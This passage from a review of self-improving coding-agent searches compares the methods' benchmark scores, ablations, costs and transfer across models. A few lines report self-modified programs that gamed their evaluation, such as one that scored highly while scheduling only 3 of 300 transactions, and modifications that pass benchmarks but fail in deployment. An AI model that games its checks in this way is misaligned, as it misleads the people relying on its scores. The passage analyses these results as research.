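where q is the share of suspected parts that really are faulty, and s is the chance of repairing a faulty part once the agent targets it. In the example, the comparison raises q from one third to one. But if the two failures had different causes, it would point to the wrong part. The proof that comparisons help assumes that the evidence is sound.

They also ran simulations, in which MGM improved faster than HGM whenever comparisons made a successful repair more likely. When they removed that advantage, MGM performed like HGM. They set the size of the advantage themselves, so the simulations show the effect of better diagnosis but not whether real agents achieve it.

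The benchmark experiments are more informative. MGM and HGM started with the same agent and used the same Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model, and each had 200 tests and 24 new agents. MGM's best agent scored 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified and HGM's scored 73.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. On Polyglot the scores were 93.2% and 77.9%, or 55 and 46 tasks out of 59. MGM's agent also scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, so its high score was not limited to the 59-task set.

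The ablations on Polyglot are harder to interpret. MGM scored 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation, which removed nearly all of its advantage over HGM, and 74.6% without hybridisation, which put it below HGM. The two kinds of comparison may depend on each other, or the full MGM run may have been unusually lucky. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few independent runs, and it would take more to tell which explanation is right.

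### Choosing changes without benchmark runs

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether a search needs benchmark results at all. Five of the eight researchers had also worked on HGM. Their method, ELITE, has no archive from which to choose parents. The latest accepted agent is always the next parent, and the method decides which changes to pass on:

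1. A model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements.
2. The agent implements each one separately, producing seven children of the same parent.
3. Simple programs check that each child compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.
4. The agent reads summaries of the children that passed, then inspects the full code of the most promising ones.
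5. It writes a new child that combines compatible ideas from them.
6. Further checks test the new child's main loop and tool calls. If it fails, the parent stays in place for the next round.

The agent inspects the children's code for changes that work well together, changes that do much the same thing, and changes that conflict, for example by expecting data in different formats. It also looks for unnecessary complexity and partly implemented ideas. These judgments, rather than benchmark scores, determine what the next agent inherits.

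In one round, a child had changed the shell tool to report whether a command failed, but the tool still timed out on very long output. Another child's tool handled long output but did not report failures. ELITE combined the two changes, and in a small test the new tool returned all 100,000 lines and the correct error code. Inspection can also make a change safer. One child's editor accepted text that was only similar to the text it had to replace, so a request to change `timeout_s` could alter `timeout_ms`. The combined version required an exact match except for spaces at the ends of lines.

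Ren, Rong and colleagues ran their main comparison on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in larger projects. They used the same model and starting agent for every method and ran each search three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average scores were:

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
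| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE came close to the other methods on SWE-bench Pro without running any candidate on a benchmark task. The other two methods guided their searches with results on those same 60 tasks, which may have inflated their scores. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which none of the searches used, only ELITE's agents clearly improved. ELITE's lead over HGM was about four tasks out of 50 on SWE-bench Verified and two on Polyglot.

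The methods had different budgets. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 810 tests and HGM ran 800, while ELITE ran for ten rounds. ELITE finished in about five hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 16 for HGM, but the methods also ran different numbers of processes in parallel.

ELITE performs somewhat worse on the target tasks because it doesn't use benchmark results. When the researchers kept its seven children but chose the one with the highest score on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the final agent scored 91.7% on the full set of 60. They ran this version only once, and it scored below ELITE on the other two benchmarks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE scored 45.6% on SWE-bench Pro and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0%.

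ELITE also cannot detect when a working program has become worse at its job. Later tests of the agents from one run showed that the score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% overall but dropped after two of the five accepted updates. In the first round with an accepted update, one of the seven children scored only 3.3%, while the others scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. The combined agent still reached 81.7%, but running each child on a few benchmark tasks would have revealed the bad one immediately. ELITE keeps no archive, so it cannot return to an earlier agent after a decline.

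ELITE needs the simple checks, which run code but not benchmark tasks. Without them, the average score across the three benchmarks was 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

Code inspection probably works best for faults visible in the code, such as the starting agent's reliance on overwriting whole files. Most of the gain in the run above came from the first accepted update. ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Opus 5.5, so it is not limited to primitive starting agents. But Ren, Rong and colleagues expect that once the obvious faults are fixed, the remaining problems will depend more on how the agent behaves during a task, which is harder to judge from its code.

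### What can be compared

Scores in the following table are comparable only within a row, because the models, starting agents and task samples differ between rows. "DGM" is the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Method | Benchmark | Models | Budget | Start | Baselines | Method's score | Equal budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | Up to 800 tests | 40.0% | DGM 53.3%, SICA 50.0% | 56.7% | Same limit, but SICA ran into errors after 360 |
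| HGM | Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder 480B and 30B | Up to 800 tests | 20.3% | DGM 27.1%, SICA 25.4% | 30.5% | Yes, in tests |
| GEA | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5, with o1 | 60 new agents | 20.0% | DGM 56.7% | 71.0% | Yes, in agents created |
| GEA | Polyglot | Same as above | 40 new agents | 38.2% | DGM 68.3% | 88.3% | Yes, in agents created |
| MGM | SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 200 tests, 24 new agents | 68.3% | HGM 73.3% | 78.3% | Yes |
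| MGM | Polyglot | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 200 tests, 24 new agents | 50.8% | HGM 77.9% | 93.2% | Yes |
| ELITE | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 rounds, no benchmark tests | 60.0% | DGM 86.7%, HGM 88.3% | 85.6% | No |
| ELITE | SWE-bench Pro | Qwen-3.7-Plus | 10 rounds, no benchmark tests | 33.3% | DGM 50.0%, HGM 48.3% | 45.6% | No |

Comparisons between rows would be misleading because the experiments were set up differently. For example, HGM scored 30.5% on Polyglot in one experiment and 77.9% in another, where it used a different model, started with a much stronger agent and had only a quarter as many tests.

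The ELITE experiments also compare HGM with the Darwin Gödel Machine, using almost equal numbers of tests. Over three runs each with DeepSeek, HGM led by 1.6 points, or about one task out of 60, and each method's scores varied by a similar amount from run to run. With Qwen, in a single run each, HGM finished one task behind. If judging agents by their clades leads to better final agents, the advantage is too small for these experiments to detect.

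## Does open-ended search cause the gains, and are they worth the cost?

The successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly compare one search with another. To find out whether the archive and the self-modification matter at all, researchers have to remove them. Zhang and colleagues tested three reduced versions of their system:

- With a fixed meta agent, the starting agent writes every change, whichever agent it is modifying. Meta Agent Search works in a similar way.
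- Without an archive, the system keeps only the newest agent that can still edit code, and always builds on that one.
- The greedy version has an archive but always builds on the top scorer, as SICA does.

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) | Estimated cost (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – | – |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | $22,000 |
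| Fixed meta agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported | not reported |

The version without an archive hardly improved, but it had to build on any child that still worked, even one much worse than its parent. The greedy version is a better test of stepping stones because it removes only the option of building on lower-scoring agents. It still gained about 20 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full method. At face value, about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on stepping stones.

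The fixed meta agent made every change with the starting agent's crude editor, while the full method's agents soon had better editors. The full method's lead may therefore come mostly from one early improvement in tools rather than a long series of improvements that build on one another. The hyperagents ablation has a similar weakness because its fixed meta agent was also very basic.

The share of children able to edit code is the most direct evidence that the agents got better at modifying themselves. The percentages correspond to 41 of 80 children for the full method and 26 of 80 for each of the two main baselines. If every child were an independent trial, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But children of the same parent share its faults, so the evidence is weaker than that.

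### One run of each version

If the SWE-bench scores for the full method and the fixed meta agent each come from 200 tasks, their difference has a standard error of about five points, so the 11-point gap is larger than test noise would usually produce. On Polyglot, luck could easily explain why the full method's best agent solved five more of the 50 tasks than the fixed version's and four more than the greedy version's.

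These calculations compare individual agents, but two runs of the same search can also take different routes and end with very different agents. Measuring this variation requires repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeats only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, consistent with scores of 38%, 42% and 42%.

The full method therefore seems to reach about 40% on these 50 tasks quite reliably, and the baselines' 28% and 30% are well below that. But each baseline has only one reported run. A greedy search may also vary more than the full method, because a misleading score can make it keep building on a poor agent for a long time.

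### The best of many noisy scores

Each search tests dozens of agents and reports the one that scored best, so that agent's score tends to reflect luck as well as ability. Repeated runs can't correct for this kind of luck, because it affects every run.

Imagine 40 agents that would all solve 40% of tasks in the long run, each tested on 60 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.063, or about 6 points.

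The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The top agent would therefore score about 54%, 14 points too high, even though it is no better than the others.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its strongest agents on another 140 tasks. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the 200-task score still includes the first 60 results. In the example, the top agent would solve about 32 of the first 60 tasks and 56 of the next 140, for a combined score of 44%, which is still four points too high.

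Real agents differ in quality, which makes it easier to pick a good one. They also take the same tasks, so an easy set raises all their scores. Fourteen points is therefore closer to a worst case than a typical one. Selection luck can't explain a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and it also inflates the baselines' scores. The full method had more working children to choose from, but in this simple model, choosing from 41 agents instead of 26 adds only about one point to the best 60-task score.

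On Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 16.5 on the full benchmark, where the best agent scored 30.7%. The starting agent scored almost the same on both, so nearly all the difference comes from the best agent's lower score on the full benchmark. Some of the difference may be luck, and some may come from changes that suited those 50 tasks.

The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks used in the search. If the best agent solved the same 19 of them again, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%. Zhang and colleagues did not report scores for the reduced versions on the full benchmark, so we don't know how much of the full method's lead on Polyglot would remain there.

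In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a small test ranks agents wrongly. They replayed 24 scaffold searches in which every candidate had a score on 300 tasks, and estimated each later candidate's score from only 60 of those tasks. For pairs whose full scores differed by at most three points, the estimates picked the better scaffold 63% of the time (chance is 50%) when each candidate had its own random tasks. Giving all candidates the same tasks, chosen because earlier candidates' results had differed on them, raised this to 73%.

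Luo and colleagues recommend brief tests during the search and more thorough ones at the end. Their method, EvalAlloc, tests the first candidates on all 300 tasks and later ones on 60. After the search, it compares the leading candidates on more tasks, drops the weaker half and repeats. Across four benchmarks and two search systems, it used about half as many test runs as full evaluation, and the scaffold it chose had a higher average score in most settings.

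### Twice the spending

All versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for the same number of iterations, but the full method's SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as either main baseline. Part of the difference arises because the full method produced more working children, and only working children go on to the 60-task test, which costs an estimated $350 per child. Testing 41 children costs about $14,000, compared with about $9,000 for 26.

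Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. They report that the version with a fixed meta agent made early gains that soon tapered off. The version without an archive made so little progress that extra money would probably have been wasted on it. The case is less clear for the other two versions, which had reached almost 40%, because nobody has shown how far either would get with another $12,000.

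They also point out that companies pay teams of engineers to build competing agents by hand. The comparison is fair for a finished search method, but the people who design the search, its prompts and its tests also have to be paid.

The price depends heavily on the model and the benchmark. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5, which probably explains why the repeated runs were on Polyglot. *SelfSearch* (2026) compares its method, which improves agents without scoring them during the search, with score-guided searches that used only ten development tasks. One search in that comparison cost $12.35 in one setting and $8.59 in another. With DeepSeek as the model, SelfSearch's agents matched or beat those from the score-guided searches on 110 other SWE-bench Verified tasks.

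### Does the designer learn from earlier designs?

An archive can help only if the model makes good use of it. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this with a method modelled on Meta Agent Search. They changed only what the meta agent saw before it wrote a new design:

- In the cumulative version, it saw every earlier agent, as in the original method.
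- In the parallel version, it saw only the seven hand-written agents that started the archive, so it could not build on its own designs.
- In the evolutionary version, it saw the seven highest-scoring agents so far.

Each version's best agent on the training questions then answered separate test questions. The test scores below are averages over three runs.

| Benchmark | Best hand-written agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
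|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta agent did worse when it saw all its earlier designs than when it saw none of them (the parallel version). Most of the difference comes from MGSM, where the parallel version led by more than ten points. On the other three benchmarks, its average lead was only 1.3 points, which is too small to mean much after three runs. It is therefore safer to conclude that seeing all the earlier designs didn't help than that it hurt.

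El and colleagues recommend the evolutionary version, which clearly beat the cumulative one. Its top 15 agents also averaged higher than the parallel version's on the training questions (53.1 against 51.2), but the parallel version scored slightly higher overall on the test questions.

The parallel version, which writes many designs without building on earlier ones and keeps the best, still beat the best hand-written agent by almost seven points. For agents of this kind, most of the improvement seems to come from repeated attempts and a good test.

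### Many agents, similar answers

A search that produces varied agents could also be useful if each question were sent to the agent that suits it best. El and colleagues therefore measured how much the agents overlapped in the training questions they answered correctly. They used cosine similarity, which GEA also uses to choose parents and which equals 1 when two agents solved exactly the same questions.

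They found that the agents often succeeded and failed on the same questions. The evolutionary version generally produced the most similar agents, as one would expect when every new design draws on the same few top designs. The parallel version had the highest coverage of the three versions, where coverage is the share of questions solved by at least one agent.

Agents in the cumulative version looked the least alike, but this was partly because many of them were weak. If two agents each solve 90 of 100 questions and their successes are unrelated, both will solve about 81 of the same questions, which gives a similarity of 0.9. Two unrelated agents that each solve 30 will have about nine in common, which gives 0.3. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they found similar trends when they counted the questions on which two agents' results differed.

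Scaffolds built by different people may vary more. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five human-designed coding agents that all used GPT-4o on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 tasks, while 184 were solved by at least one agent and only 52 by all five. However, some of this variety would also appear across five runs of the same agent, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time.

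### When does the design cost pay off?

A hand-written agent from a published paper costs nothing to design, while a searched one has to earn back the cost of the search. El and colleagues compare the cost per correct answer. Write C for the design cost, c₁ and p₁ for the searched agent's cost and success rate per question, and c₀ and p₀ for those of the hand-written agent. After n questions, the searched agent is cheaper per correct answer if

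(C + n·c₁) / (n·p₁) < c₀ / p₀

For example, if a hand-written agent costs 1 cent per question and is right half the time, each correct answer costs 2 cents. A searched agent that costs 1.1 cents per question and is right 60% of the time brings that down to about 1.83 cents, so a $20 search pays for itself after 20,000 questions. If the searched agent costs 1.3 cents per question, each correct answer costs about 2.17 cents even before counting the search, so the search never pays for itself.

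In the experiments, the agents found by search cost more to run on average than the hand-written ones, and the cumulative version produced the most expensive ones. Only the parallel version broke even, after about 15,000 questions on DROP and on MMLU. On MGSM and GPQA, no version recovered its design cost at any scale.

This measure leaves out the harm done by wrong answers, and accuracy matters only through its effect on the cost per correct answer. It makes most sense when a reliable checker can discard wrong answers, as El and colleagues say. A company that loses an hour of an engineer's time with every bad patch might pay more per correct one. Running costs still matter for coding agents, though, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that their higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the starting agent.

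### Independent sampling with the same budget

The parallel version suggests a simple alternative to open-ended search, which is to ask the model for many designs from scratch, test them and keep the best. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared this approach with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs much as AlphaEvolve does. One test was to design scaffolds for AIME mathematics competition problems, with a limit on the number of evaluations.

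When the researchers evaluated each scaffold three times, independent sampling produced the highest-scoring scaffold of any search method. With ten evaluations, scores on the problems used for selection fell for all the methods, and the difference disappeared. The researchers estimated a 0.49 probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was better than independent sampling's. On the test problems, all the searched scaffolds did worse than one that people can write in a few lines, which asks the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

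Gideoni and colleagues also gave each method $20 per problem to improve mathematical bounds. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems. Another simple method, which shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, matched or beat it on six. Earlier programs may therefore be useful even without an elaborate rule for choosing among them. Restating one of the problems in a better form improved the result far more than any change of search method. In most of these systems, people choose the form of the problem in advance.

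Even a comparison with equal numbers of programs can be unfair, because a model reads much more text when it revises an earlier program than when it writes one from scratch. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five programming and geometry tasks. Generating one evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as generating one from scratch.

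With the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it did better by 23% to 28%. The goal of that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. On that task, the programs kept improving through many small edits.

Oved and colleagues call evolution's usual advantage over sampling largely an artifact of how the search budget is counted, but their own figures suggest that the counting matters less than they claim. Evolution led by an average of 9% when both methods generated the same number of programs and by 7% when both used the same number of tokens. Checking the winning programs made a much bigger difference. On one task, a program that appeared to beat sampling fivefold had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and evolution's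 lead fell to 2% once the researchers excluded such programs.

These searches were for ordinary programs, and costs are split differently for agents. At $350 for 60 tasks, testing a coding agent can cost far more than writing it. Giving two searches the same number of tests therefore comes closer to equalizing their spending than having them write the same number of agents.

### Tools written during the task

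A third alternative uses no prior search. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. It adds instructions for writing new tools as scripts, and a reminder after every step to consider whether a tool would help. The agent writes its tools while it works on a problem and does not keep them for the next one.

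Some of these tools resemble those the longer searches found. One edits files and warns the agent when it can't find the text to replace, whereas the standard shell command `sed` fails silently. Others suit a single problem, such as a script that displays library catalogue records in readable form. A search that selects for average performance over many projects would be unlikely to keep a tool like that.

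On the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the HGM experiment, Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0% without any prior search, 8.3 points more than HGM and 11.7 more than the Darwin Gödel Machine. But Xia and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from that experiment, where the searches started from an agent that scored 40.0%. The agents in that experiment used GPT-5 mini to attempt the tasks. With the same model, mini-SWE-agent solves 59.8% of the full benchmark without making any tools, so much of Live-SWE-agent's lead probably comes from a better starting scaffold.

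The comparison with mini-SWE-agent itself is more informative. On all 500 tasks, making tools added 3.2 to 4.8 points with each of four models, usually at a slightly higher running cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was 4.8 points on the full benchmark but 14 points (from 62% to 76%) in an ablation on 50 tasks. In that ablation, the agent reached only 64% when it had the instructions without the repeated reminder.

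Weak models can do worse with this method. GPT-5 Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 tasks because the model misunderstood the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. A search that tested its agents would have rejected this design for GPT-5 Nano.

Live-SWE-agent shows that a good hand-written scaffold and a short prompt can outperform an expensive search that starts from a primitive agent. Search can still improve a good scaffold, since ELITE later raised mini-swe-agent's score by more than 11 points. Xia and colleagues themselves suggest saving useful tools for later tasks, which would let Live-SWE-agent accumulate some improvements, as an archive does.

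### The case for longer searches

Defenders of open-ended search reply that short comparisons miss its main benefit, because stepping stones lead to gains late in a run, after independent sampling has made most of its progress. Results from Oved and colleagues partly support this. The team ran out of independent samples, so they could compare the methods over only about the first fifth of the evolutionary runs. By then, sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still getting better. The team therefore regards its estimates of evolution's lead as lower bounds.

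Other comparisons also favour building on earlier work. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a search for research ideas that improve the training of nanoGPT, a small language model. After one round of 80 ideas, the search stayed ahead of independent sampling with the same number of attempts, though the two may have used different numbers of tokens. *EvoFlux* (2026) evolves sequences of tool calls for small models. When matched for compute, it outperformed ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool use, with three of the four models tested.

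For scaffolds, Luo and colleagues found that candidates stayed relatively weak when the search received no scores, and did much better with scores from even a few random tasks. So feedback helps a model design agents. But most of the improvement came early in their 80-proposal runs, contrary to the argument for long searches. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their system would keep improving beyond 80 iterations.

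The benefit of building on earlier agents may depend on how much code an agent contains. An agent in Meta Agent Search is a single function, which a model can write from scratch in one reply, so the search loses little by ignoring earlier designs. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine combines a new editor, a summariser, repeated attempts and a way to choose between patches. A model would struggle to add all of these correctly in one step, but a search that builds on earlier agents can add them one at a time. The greedy version can do that too, so this supports building on earlier agents but doesn't show that a search needs its lower-scoring ones.

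## Do discovered designs still help with other tasks and newer models?

A coding search that costs $22,000 is easier to justify if the agent it finds is also useful on other tasks and keeps its advantage when users switch to a newer model. Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested both by running finished agents, unchanged, on new benchmarks and with new models. The transfer experiment with hyperagents instead moved a meta agent to a new task and let it write new task agents there.

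### From school mathematics to other questions

Hu and colleagues took the three best agents from their search on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics benchmark, and tested them on seven other benchmarks, still using GPT-3.5. The scores below are out of 100, and the three transferred agents are listed from lowest to highest.

| Benchmark | Best hand-written agent | Transferred agents |
|---|---|---|
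| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.6 | 64.5, 64.9, 69.5 |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0 | 27.6, 30.1, 31.2 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 78.5 | 80.6, 81.5, 82.6 |
| ASDiv (simple word problems) | 89.2 | 89.8, 89.9, 91.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 65.8 | 70.4, 70.4, 71.9 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.9 | 62.4, 64.8, 67.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 28.6, 28.7, 29.9 |

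The best transferred agent beat the best hand-written one by 25.9 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on GSM-Hard. Even the weakest of the three transferred agents led by 20.9 and 9.6 points, so picking the best of three doesn't explain the gains. But both benchmarks are closely related to MGSM, the one used in the search. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, and GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. On SVAMP and ASDiv, where the hand-written agents already did well, the gains were small and the confidence intervals overlap.

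The DROP result is better evidence of transfer to a different kind of task. The 6.1-point gain is well outside the margin of error, though it is less than half the gain from searching on DROP itself. Many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on facts from a passage, which may be why agents developed for mathematics helped.

On MMLU the differences were within the margin of error, and on GPQA all three agents scored below the best hand-written agent. The agent that scored highest on MGSM, the original task, scored lowest of the three on both, so performance on MGSM did not predict which agent would be most useful on other tasks.

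### The same agents with stronger models

For ARC, the grid puzzles, Hu and colleagues kept the task and changed the model. They took the three agents that had done best with GPT-3.5 and ran them with three other models from 2024:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6.0% | 4.3% | 17.7% | 25.3% |
| Self-Refine | 6.7% | 6.3% | 23.0% | 39.3% |
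| Searched agent 1 | 13.7% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 38.7% |
| Searched agent 2 | 13.3% | 8.3% | 32.3% | 39.7% |
| Searched agent 3 | 12.7% | 9.7% | 37.0% | 48.3% |

Agent 1, which makes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, was narrowly the best of the three with GPT-3.5 but the weakest with every other model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it did no better than the much simpler Self-Refine. Agent 3, which has simpler feedback but refines its answers more, became the best. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5, unlike the stronger models, needed elaborate feedback because it was poor at judging and correcting answers.

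This is a reason to keep the archive after a search ends. A user who had saved only agent 1 would have lost its whole advantage after moving to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing a few other archived agents with the new model would have found agent 3, and would have been much cheaper than another search.

### Big gains on one benchmark, almost none on the other

Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests with the best agents from their two main searches. The SWE-bench scores below come from 200 tasks and the Polyglot scores from the full benchmark.

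| Benchmark | Model attempting the tasks | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
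| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support that claim. On Polyglot, the two Claude models each solved only about three more of the 225 tasks, which is well within the noise, so those results show only that the evolved agent did not make performance worse.

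With the starting agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower on SWE-bench than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the evolved agent it scored 9.5 points higher. The starting agent seems to have limited both models so much that it hid the difference between them.

The uneven pattern may arise because a scaffold suits the family of models it was developed with. The SWE-bench agent evolved with a Claude model and helped Claude most, while the Polyglot agent evolved with o3-mini and helped only o3-mini. But another result counts against this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, it scored 28.9%, compared with a reported starting score of 14.2%. That starting score is o3-mini's, so the scaffold developed with Claude helped o3-mini almost as much as the one developed with o3-mini.

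A new scaffold seems more likely to help when the old one was the main obstacle for that model on that task. With the starting agent, the Claude models already solved about a third of the Polyglot exercises, which mostly involve writing one file from scratch. Being able to edit only by overwriting whole files is a small handicap there, but a much larger one in a big project like Django. This is only a reasonable guess, since the evidence covers three models and one evolved agent per benchmark.

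### Between benchmarks and programming languages

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. That is nine more tasks out of 200, which could be luck.

The result is surprising because the Polyglot agent had also acquired string replacement and line-range viewing, the features that seemed to drive the early gains on SWE-bench. Other parts of the agent may have hurt its performance, such as its code for reading test output from small exercises, which may not work well in a large repository.

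Zhang and colleagues also ran a search mainly on the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the full search and somewhat worse on the other languages. It still clearly outperformed both the starting agent and Aider on languages that were not in the search. This fits the changes the searches made, since a better file editor or a second attempt is useful in any language.

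More recent evidence on transfer is less favourable. In the 2026 experiments with ELITE, the agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved greatly on the benchmark that had guided their search but showed no clear improvement on two others. ELITE, which chooses changes by inspecting code, did better on those two. A search guided by scores may therefore find changes that help more on its own benchmark than on coding in general.

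All these tests move an agent from one benchmark to another. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, Sakana AI lists self-modifications that "pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" among the failures it has seen in two years of building such systems. The company gives no examples or frequencies, but it helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine and has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

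### Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Hu and colleagues argue that search will replace hand-written agents because, in the history of machine learning, learned solutions eventually replace hand-made ones. But the same pattern suggests that training might replace the scaffold altogether, including scaffolds found by search. For example, chain-of-thought began as an instruction in a prompt, and developers later trained models such as o1 to reason at length without being asked. SICA's results also suggest this, since o3-mini scored higher alone than inside the agent.

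Replacing the model can also raise scores more than improving the scaffold does. On ARC, plain chain-of-thought with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25.3%, almost twice the score of the best agent found by search with GPT-3.5. On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent, a tiny scaffold, scores higher with GPT-5 mini than the agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to find for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some parts of a scaffold, however, do work that training can't move into a model's weights:

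- Outside tools: a model can predict whether a patch will pass a test, but someone or something has to run the test to find out.
- Parallel attempts: several independent patches give the agent a choice, and running tests on them can show which one works.
- External memory: a stored note can contain facts that arose after training and can outlast the conversation in which the agent learned them.

This reply shows that agents will continue to need some scaffold, but not that the scaffold has to be elaborate or that anyone has to search for it. A strong model with a shell can write its own editing tool when it needs one, as Live-SWE-agent does. The tool still runs outside the model, but the model now designs it.

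The six changes behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent illustrate the difference. Trying again after an empty patch makes up for a mistake that a better model should rarely make. Two other changes let the agent view selected lines and replace exact strings, which a capable model can do through a shell. The later changes should last longer. Summarising old messages helps as long as conversations can exceed the model's length limit, and comparing several patches helps as long as attempts vary and tests can distinguish between them. The first three changes probably account for about two-thirds of the gain, so most of it may come from features that newer models can supply themselves.

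But better models can also make a scaffold more valuable. Hu and colleagues expected this for MMLU and GPQA, where they thought GPT-3.5 knew too little for any workflow to help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points on SWE-bench from the scaffold, compared with 30 for its predecessor, which is consistent with this. With the starting agent, it solved only 19.0% of the tasks, even though it could have edited files through the shell. An awkward tool may be worse than none if the model keeps using it instead of the shell.

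Results with 2026 models are mixed. Papers still report large gains from searches that start with a primitive agent, as with MGM on Polyglot. These gains show that a bad scaffold still hurts newer models' performance, but not that the models need an elaborate one.

ELITE's test with mini-swe-agent and Claude Opus 5.5 addresses the objection more directly, because both the model and the starting scaffold were strong. The gain of more than 11 points on SWE-bench Pro suggests that automatic improvement still helps a current model, although the gain is only seven tasks. ELITE keeps no archive, so the result provides little evidence about whether open-ended search is the best way to get that improvement.

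### What SWE-bench Verified can still measure

Newer models have also made SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind many of these claims, much less informative, because scores are close to saturation. MGM's starting agent, which used an open model with 35 billion parameters, already solved 68.3% of the tasks in its sample, well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's best score in 2025.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, and that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well and stopped using it.

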